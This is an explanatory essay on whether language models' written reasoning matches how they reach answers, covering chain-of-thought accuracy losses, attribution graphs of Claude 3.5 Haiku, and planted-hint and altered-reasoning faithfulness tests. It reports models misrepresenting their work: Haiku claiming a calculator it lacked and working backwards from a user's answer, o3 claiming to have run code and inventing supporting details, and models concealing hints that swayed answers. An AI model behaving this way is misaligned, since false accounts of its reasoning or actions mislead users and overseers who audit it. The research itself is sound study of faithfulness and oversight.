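In the grammar task, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model saw fifteen valid strings and judged whether a new one followed the same rules. People can often do this without being able to say how, and in some studies they do worse when told to look for the rules. Liu and colleagues could run eight models both with and without a chain of thought, and seven did worse with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 6 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 9, while three other Llama models, which were not far above chance without it, lost about 2 each.

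The most widely quoted figure from this work, a loss of 36 points, compares two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while o1-preview, whose built-in reasoning Liu and colleagues could not switch off, scored 57.7%. The models may differ in ways besides reasoning, so GPT-4o's own loss of 23 points is better evidence.

In the face recognition task, each model saw an artificial image of a person and had to find the same person among five candidates. Liu and colleagues generated the candidates to match on race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those features could not distinguish them. All six models did worse with a chain of thought, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 66.0% to 54.6%. The results for two InternVL2 models mean little, because both scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

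In the third task, three models had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. They went through the list up to fifteen times and got feedback on every guess. One feature predicted the label with 80% accuracy, but only the number plate identified each vehicle. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and learn the exceptions more slowly. GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass when it answered directly, but with a chain of thought it still got only about eight right after fifteen passes.

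The other three tasks did not show a consistent loss. In the logic task, six models judged whether two statements could both be true, such as "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People get worse at this if they first explain how an inconsistent pair could both hold. But a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from near chance to 94%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus lost 5 and 4 points on the same statements.

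The cup task showed two cups of different shapes, one containing water. Five models chose how much water to add to the other so that both would spill at the same angle. The changes in performance ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2, and none was statistically significant.

In the apartment task, four models picked the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. Both Claude models did better when they reasoned first, and GPT-4o did better only when the best apartment was clearly better than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 42% to 6% when the apartments were closest in quality, but largely because it often failed to return an answer after reasoning.

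### Why only three losses carried over

Liu and colleagues argue that when putting things into words makes people perform worse, it also makes models perform worse if they share the limitation that causes the loss. Language is bad at capturing complicated statistical patterns and fine differences between faces, and verbal reasoning favours broad rules over arbitrary exceptions. Both problems could affect a model trained on human text.

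In the other tasks, people have a limitation or an ability that models lack. The participants in the logic study had no training in logic, whereas a model's training text contains a great deal of it. People solve the cup problem better by imagining the movement than by talking it through, but a model with no experience of movement lacks that ability, so words can't disrupt it. In the apartment study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and could not remember them all. The models could refer back to every statement, and they mostly reasoned by adding up the features.

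These explanations are reasonable, but Liu and colleagues concede that their changes to the tasks may have removed the effect. For example, they replaced free drawing of a water level with a choice among four marks. A model with a limited memory might do worse on the apartment task.

The researchers also tested whether human research helps predict where chain-of-thought reasoning fails. Across all six tasks, they had measured 50 differences between performance with and without chain of thought, which they compared with 378 from an earlier survey. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 survey results had as large an average loss. Human research is therefore useful for finding failures, although half the tasks it suggested produced no consistent loss.

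### Does written reasoning still hurt newer models?

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Developers have since trained many models to write long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning still lowers accuracy in some cases. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if strings were palindromes. Given four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right with reasoning switched off and 88.6% with it on. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the benchmark's easier tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to benefit from reasoning on several tasks, but this comparison is weak because the model's "non-thinking" setting does not really stop it from reasoning.

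The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of reasoning, peaks, and then falls. To see how this happens, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off models' reasoning after each step and made them answer. Models often had the right answer early, then reasoned their way to a wrong one, usually through faulty logic or by reinterpreting an image. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average.

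A real system could stop there only if it already knew the answer, and a model that keeps changing its guess will sometimes be right by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. In most of their comparisons, models were more accurate with full reasoning than with none. On one set of math problems, full reasoning raised the accuracy of the model R1-VL from 26% to 53%.

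*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the grammar task. Models had to infer the pattern behind a set of paired symbols. With written reasoning, GPT-4o was right 9.0% of the time, little better than the 6.25% expected by chance. When the researchers instead read its answer from its next-token probabilities, it was right 21.4% of the time. They call this result suggestive rather than conclusive because they used one prompt and small samples.

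*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the idea to tests of social bias, which may also depend on statistical patterns that a model has learned without stating them. It found important limits to the parallel with grammar learning. Where reasoning reduces this bias, losing the pattern is an improvement.

None of these studies repeated the face or vehicle experiments, and most used fairly small models. They show that written reasoning can still make performance worse, but not whether the strongest models of late 2026 would fail on the tasks where Liu and colleagues' models did.

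### Three explanations of the loss

One explanation is that people cannot put the relevant information into words. Chin and Schooler cite a study in which describing a wine impaired later recognition of it only among regular drinkers without formal training. These drinkers could presumably taste differences they had no words for, whereas experts had the words and non-drinkers did not notice the differences. Participants were not randomly assigned to these groups, but a later study that trained people to recognise mushrooms got similar results. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition among people who had learned by looking, and tended to improve it among those who had learned concepts for describing mushrooms.

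But the limits of language can't fully explain the impairment. In several face studies, more accurate descriptions did not lead to better recognition. Describing one face also impaired memory for other, undescribed faces, and in one experiment describing a car impaired memory for faces too.

The explanation is weaker still for models. The image or the example strings stay in the input during a chain of thought, so a poor description can only do harm if the model relies on it instead of them. Liu and colleagues also ran an easier face task in which the candidates no longer had to fit the same description, and reasoning still lowered accuracy. In the vehicle task, words could express all the relevant information, because a number plate is already text.

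A second possibility is that talking shifts attention to whatever is easy to describe. People recognise faces largely as wholes, but describe them feature by feature. In one experiment that Chin and Schooler review, participants watched the robbery video and then looked at large letters made up of small ones. Those who named the small letters became worse at identifying the robber, and those who named the large letters became better, though neither group had described him. The loss can disappear after people listen to music or work on a maze, which suggests that their memory of the face is intact. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, likewise argue that the visual memory survives alongside the verbal one. They cite one of the 1990 experiments, in which the loss was smaller when participants had less time to respond.

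This explanation fits the human results on faces better, although Chin and Schooler acknowledge that surprisingly little research has measured the shift directly. It may also apply to models that describe a face and then give too little weight to the image, but accuracy scores alone cannot confirm that it does.

The vehicle task gives the best evidence for a third explanation, that a simple stated rule replaces a better unstated method. GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought levelled off at 80%, the same score it would get by following the tempting rule and ignoring the exceptions. When Liu and colleagues strongly prompted it to match number plates, the loss in accuracy disappeared. GPT-4o could therefore solve the task while reasoning in writing, but without that prompt it reasoned about the wrong thing. The same explanation would also fit the students who chose courses using criteria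 that were easy to state but unhelpful.

It works less well for grammar, where prompts that steered models towards more suitable kinds of reasoning helped a little but left most of the gap. A method that explores several lines of reasoning raised GPT-4o's score only from 62.5% to 64.6% on a subset where the model scored 94.0% by answering directly. The models may have been unable to put a good enough rule into words, or to apply one. Chin and Schooler expect different mechanisms to explain verbal overshadowing in different situations, and the same is probably true of models.

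### When the request changes the strategy

In the vehicle task, GPT-4o's written rule may well have accurately described how it chose its labels, since its errors were the ones the rule would produce. But the rule would not describe how GPT-4o labels vehicles when it answers directly, because then it also gets the exceptions right. An auditor who asked for reasoning would learn about a worse strategy that the request had caused.

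The new strategy can also be better. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which models chose between gambles. They nearly always picked the option with the highest expected value when they used a chain of thought, but chose erratically without one, sometimes ignoring the probabilities. The calculation such a model writes out would therefore not show how it chooses when it has to answer at once. Reasoning can also change what a model takes a question to mean. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), it makes models read "some" and "or" more literally, so that "some" no longer rules out "all".

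Suppose a bank's model normally approves or declines loans without comment, and an auditor asks it to reason step by step about fifty applications. It might apply a fixed debt limit to all fifty, though it makes exceptions in its everyday work. To check, the auditor can run the same applications with and without the written reasoning. If many decisions change, and more than change when the auditor repeats a run, the written reasoning does not describe the everyday process. Matching decisions are weaker evidence that it does, because two different strategies can give the same answers.

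The auditor could instead ask for an explanation after each decision, when it can no longer change that decision, but the explanation may be a confabulation. It also stays in the conversation and can influence later decisions, so it is safer to ask in a separate copy of the conversation. A playbook can't be kept separate in this way because the model uses it to make decisions, and some playbooks that models write for themselves lower their success rate.

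## Do models' explanations match the computations found inside them?

Because different strategies can lead to the same decisions, checking the steps in a model's account means comparing it with the computation itself. Researchers have done this for only a few kinds of problem, mostly in arithmetic, where the possible methods are easy to list. The clearest case comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59, then asked it how it had done so.

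### What an attribution graph is

A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that process each token. Each of its 30 million units, called *features*, is rarely active, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

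An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how these features led from one prompt to one output. Each node is a feature, a token of the prompt or a possible output, and each arrow shows how much one node directly raised or lowered another. To keep the influences simple, the researchers fix the model's attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the strength

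$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The total input to $t$ is the sum of the arrows leading to it. Extra nodes stand for whatever the imitation fails to reproduce. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so software removes the unimportant ones, and researchers group similar features by hand.

Because the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, they asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". So Haiku had taken the intermediate step that a person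 would describe, although the graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", it works on the size of the sum and on its last digit in parallel.

Some features respond to numbers of roughly the right size. They activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Other features, for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, activate a feature for exactly that combination. This combination feature works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

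Neither path contains the answer. The first raises the probability of numbers around 92, and the second raises the probability of 85, 95, 105 and so on. Only 95 gets strong support from both. (The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision, which narrows the estimate.)

Anthropic's researchers tested this by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path broke down but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, as we would expect if the 8 came from adding 9 to 9 and the rest came from the estimate. But doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92, so the description is not exact.

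The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one, Haiku was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the entry performs the addition it is labeled with.

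### What Haiku wrote about it

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got there. Haiku wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the new wording had not made Haiku switch to the school method.

The mismatch probably arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition from different examples. Where the training text gives a sum and its answer without working, training strengthens whatever computation produces the right number. Where the text explains a sum, it usually describes carrying, and training makes the model more likely to write that. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers this only as a possible reason. The researchers traced how Haiku produced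 the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

"Carried the 1" might be a fair description at a higher level, since nobody expects people to report the activity of their neurons. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and models both explain an answer by justifying it in terms of the subject, and that critics are wrong to demand a trace of the mechanism from models. Haiku's reply fully justifies its answer by showing why 95 is right, but the question was how Haiku got 95.

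In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also accept that a faithful account can leave out some internal computations, but it must identify the causes that mattered and describe correctly how they relate. They class the addition account as "lossy, not false" because it leaves out the lookup tables.

This seems too lenient. The account is right about which inputs matter, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5, but it gets the relation between the steps wrong. In the school method, the tens depend on the ones because of the carried 1. Haiku's size estimate barely changed when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path, which suggests that the estimate doesn't depend on a carry. A more decisive test would be to replace the entry for 6 and 9 with one for 0 and 2, which produces no carry. The school method would then give 82, while Haiku's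 parallel paths should give 92.

Haiku could have given an accurate account in plain words by writing that the sum was a little over 90 and had to end in 5.

### How other models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the activations for a number $a$ lie close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. Apart from a fixed matrix, the position of $a$ depends on

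$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right],$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair puts the number on a circle, like the position of a clock hand that goes round once every $T$. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position, so that circle encodes the last digit.

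Adding two numbers on a circle means turning the hand by both amounts. On the circle with period 10, ignoring full turns, 36 is 0.6 of a turn and 59 is 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand at 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which leaves the hand at 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models use this method, which earlier researchers found in much smaller networks and named the "Clock" algorithm.

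To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number. They then inserted activations for the right number and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The complete activations raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The researchers could not isolate how the model combines two helices into one, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods.

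In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) instead started from individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They found that many important neurons follow simple rules. When Llama3-8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and the neurons' combined effect makes 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

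To check a rule, the researchers disabled all the neurons that implemented it. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules applied to each problem.

The two papers disagree about some of the same models, with one describing a single procedure and the other a loose collection of rules. They may partly be describing the same thing, because a neuron that responds to a position on the circle with period 10 will look like a rule about last digits. The features in Haiku partly fit both descriptions, but a few, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit the circles.

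Neither team found a carrying procedure. Carrying would be awkward for these models because they read a number such as 36 as one token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might add differently. Neither team asked its models to explain how they add, so the results show what an accurate explanation would have to include but don't measure how often models give a false one.

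Knowing the real method also helps predict a model's mistakes. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time, and all three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied had more trouble with larger numbers. A reader who believed that the models carried digits would have little reason to expect either result.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue from findings of this kind that a model's output usually comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. When a person explains something well, we can usually infer that they can also do it well, because both abilities tend to come from the same understanding. In a model, the two abilities may come from different mechanisms. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, there may be no single strategy behind an answer for the model to describe when asked.

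### A real calculation, an invented one and one worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also examined three cases in which Haiku wrote its reasoning before its answer.

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

In the second, Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For instance, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be near 1 or −1.

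In the third case, the problem required multiplying the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so a reader who checked the step might take 0.8 for ordinary rounding. In the graph, however, Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so that the later multiplication would give 4.

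Two experiments support this reading. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested in the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number. When they added suggestions to the square-root problem, Haiku did some second-guessing but always computed the root of 64 as 8 and reached the right answer.

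Researchers can vary the hint without access to the model's internals, and others have done so on a much larger scale. Unlike those experiments, the graph shows how the hint produced the false step inside the model. It does not show why Haiku relied on the hint, because the method does not trace what directs the model's attention.

### Claims about actions

The calculator claim was easy to refute because it described an action outside the model. If a model writes that it ran a program, searched the web or opened a file, a log of its tool use shows whether it did.

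In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported many false claims of this kind from a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often wrote that it had run some. In some conversations it wrote that it had run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. When users questioned such claims, o3 often produced more invented details to support them. It has also written to users that it spent a weekend on research, though it responded too quickly for that to be true.

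Many of these claims would be true of a person who had done the same task. A programmer who reports a numerical result, for example, probably did run code on a laptop. The claims therefore resemble the story about carrying, in which the model wrote what a human would have written. But some could also help a model by making poor work look thorough, so they may not all be innocent imitation. A log can show that the action never happened, but not why the model claimed it.

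Logs can't show much about a model's reasoning either. If a bank's model writes that it looked up an applicant's credit record, the log can show whether it did, but not whether the record affected the decision.

### What the internal evidence can miss

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, but modern models write thousands of words of reasoning. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers make such graphs for models with public weights, so they can at least check the method on those models.

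These gaps matter most when a conclusion depends on something being absent, because a graph without a carry step doesn't prove that no carry took place. The intervention results are stronger evidence because they come from Haiku itself. But the researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the addition tests, so they could have missed a carry that worked by changing those patterns.

Internal evidence can also make a false account look true. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find a given digit of a number written in another base. For a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

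$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is again 15. The models got 99.83% of new problems right. Probes could read each intermediate quantity from the activations almost perfectly, as if the models were following the formula.

The models probably did not use the intermediate quantities that the probes detected. The probes read these quantities best at the position of the token for $D$, so Darade and Thorat replaced the information that the output drew from that position with the corresponding information from another problem. If the position supplied an intermediate result such as $N/B^D$, changing any of the three inputs should have affected the answer. When the other problem differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed.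 When it differed only in $D$, the models gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The position therefore passed on which digit to find, not the quotient that the probes had detected there. A further search suggested that the models keep the three inputs mostly separate and combine them late.

These models were tiny, were not trained on ordinary text and never explained anything. They may also combine the inputs in some way that the tests missed. Even so, the result shows how an auditor could mistake an unfaithful account for a faithful one. If such a model wrote that it had divided, rounded down and taken a remainder, an auditor with a probe would find all three results in the activations and might accept the account.

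It is also hard to tell whether an explanation draws on the computation behind the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions attributing a wrong answer to an expert. The sentence strongly affected the answers of three small models, but their later explanations almost never mentioned it. The computation that writes the explanation may not use the expert's opinion, or it may use the opinion without mentioning it in the text.

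To distinguish these, Eftekharizadeh looked for a pattern in the activations that encoded the expert's choice, and altered it while the model was explaining. In one model the pattern predicted the choice very well ($R^2 = 0.95$), and altering it had a clear effect. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the choice, produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed one such test, although the alterations being compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments leave open whether the explanations make any use of what caused the answers.

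## Does the reasoning a model writes before answering show how it reached the answer?

Lindsey and colleagues needed an attribution graph to see that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a user's answer to a cosine problem, and nobody can study millions of conversations that way. Researchers therefore usually test written reasoning without examining the model's internals. In a *planted-hint test*, they add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an *altered-reasoning test*, they cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and check whether the answer changes.

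Researchers can plant a hint in the prompt to test whether the model's written reasoning mentions a factor that affected the answer. They can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it at all. A model's reasoning can pass either test and fail the other, which explains much of the disagreement about how far to trust it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features, such as an answer attributed to an authority, to difficult reasoning problems. The models' answers moved towards the suggested ones, but their reasoning gave other reasons and never mentioned the suggestion.

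In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised these rates modestly, but the improvement then levelled off.

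Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced a model only if the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was added. For example, if a model answered B without a hint and the hint pointed to D, staying with B or moving to C didn't count.

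A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning from the influenced runs and judged whether it relied on the hint openly. The five kinds of hint that Young wrote as text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of them:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced runs that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced runs}} = \frac{7161}{10276} = 69.7\%.$$

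Dividing by all 35,856 hinted questions that Young ran would give a misleading 20%. A model that ignored nearly every hint would appear to be leaving its use of hints out of its reasoning, when it had little to disclose.

| Hint | What Young added to the question | Influenced runs | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
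| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags containing an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The letter an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer from a database entered without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint reordered the options so that the target always came first. It influenced only 186 runs, and Sonnet did not rate those runs because the hint added no text to acknowledge.

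Disclosure rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. But the figures depend heavily on how disclosure is judged. Young also used a procedure that searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models. With this procedure, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The word search counted any mention of a professor as disclosure, whereas Sonnet judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view.

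In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers it influenced, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more generous, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Disclosure rates are therefore useful for comparing models or hints within one experiment, but they are not fixed properties of a model. Even in Young's test, R1 did not acknowledge the hint in a quarter of the answers it influenced.

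The differences between hints are more informative than the overall rate. Models usually mentioned hints that involved cheating, but more often left out ordinary social influences. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, written reasoning is most likely to leave out influences that look unremarkable, including many everyday ones.

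### The thinking text and the final answer

Reasoning models write a long *thinking text*, which a company may or may not show to users, and then a final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) took 10,506 influenced cases from the same experiment and searched each text separately for words connected with the hint. Only the thinking text contained such words in 55.4% of cases, both texts did in 32.4%, neither did in 11.8%, and only the final answer did in 0.5%.

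The share of influenced cases that mentioned the hint only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained a hint-related word, though 93.0% of its thinking texts did.

These percentages are rough. The search words included "evaluation", "source" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to a hint, and are more likely to appear in a text of several thousand words than in a short answer. The prompt also told the models to select one option and didn't ask what had influenced them, so some answers may have left out the hint for brevity. Still, a user who reads only the final answer will often miss an influence that the thinking text mentions. An account of strategy based on the thinking text therefore deserves more trust than one based on the explanation in the final answer.

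### Is reasoning unfaithful if it omits the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the planted-hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. Any short text leaves things out, and reasoning that omits the hint might describe everything else correctly.

To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many answers to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and a professor's suggestion as the hint, the chance was nearly 90% for the small model Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was a metadata tag or a black square beside the suggested answer, extra attempts made almost no difference for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise under the professor hint as evidence that the written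 reasoning is incomplete. But a user normally sees only one attempt, so a mention of the hint in another attempt wouldn't help them.

Their second argument is better. They looked at whether reasoning that never names the hint can still carry the hint's effect to the answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the hinted question and the reasoning it produces. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaged over questions,

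$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model is given the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote for that version. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises it from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. The hint would then have affected the answer mainly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

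With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect in all three small models, on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually larger for metadata tags, and the indirect effect for black squares. So some reasoning that fails the planted-hint test does help to produce the answer. (The model they used to detect mentions of hints was unreliable, missing about two-thirds of them, though two of their other tests gave similar results on a stricter sample.)

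But written reasoning can carry an influence into the answer without disclosing it. Haiku's false cosine value did this, because the final multiplication used it. If a bank's model emphasised an applicant's debts because of the postcode, its refusal might follow from what it wrote about debts, but an auditor would not learn that an identical applicant from another district would have got the loan. It is fair to call such reasoning "incomplete" only when the missing factor is minor, and the planted-hint test is designed to select runs in which the missing factor changed the answer.

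### Cutting the reasoning short or altering it

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote first. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, typically writing about four sentences for each question. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and had the model continue from there.

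The table gives results for five of the eight sets. A dependence score of 0 means the change never affected the answer. The score is higher when more answers change, and when changes late in the reasoning still affect the answer.

| Questions | % correct without → with reasoning | Dependence score, cut short | Dependence score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 → 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
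| LogiQA (logic) | 42 → 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 → 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 → 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 → 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the easy science questions it almost never did, so what the model wrote there was not how it reached the answer. Reasoning can also affect answers without improving them. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the dependence score was the second highest.

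Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways reasoning might help regardless of its content. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning allowed the model the same extra computation but did not raise accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning, so the benefit did not depend on the exact phrasing.

Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. The pattern also held for addition, where a model that can already do the sum internally has little need for written steps. Models relied on the steps more when adding sixteen numbers than when adding two, and the larger models relied on them less at each level of difficulty.

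In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. For Gemma 2 9B, a small model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed its written reasoning most where it was least accurate.

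The comparison was not quite fair, because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the mathematics problems but inserted false statements in the others, so they tried both kinds of change on both kinds of task. False statements in the school problems led to errors in only 6.5% of cases, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task led to errors in 64.5%. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to the task and 0.8% to the kind of change.

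That seems to understate how much the change itself matters. On the same harder arithmetic task, false statements had led to errors in less than a quarter of cases. Difficulty matters a great deal, but a model may still use a false number even when it ignores a false remark.

It is also hard to tell how a model recovered from an error. It still had the original question and the correct earlier steps, so it may have worked out the missing step again. Recovery shows that the model did not need that particular sentence, but not that it normally ignores its reasoning. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from open corrections, but the share they classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the judging model's instructions, so only the rate of wrong answers is reliable.

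### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

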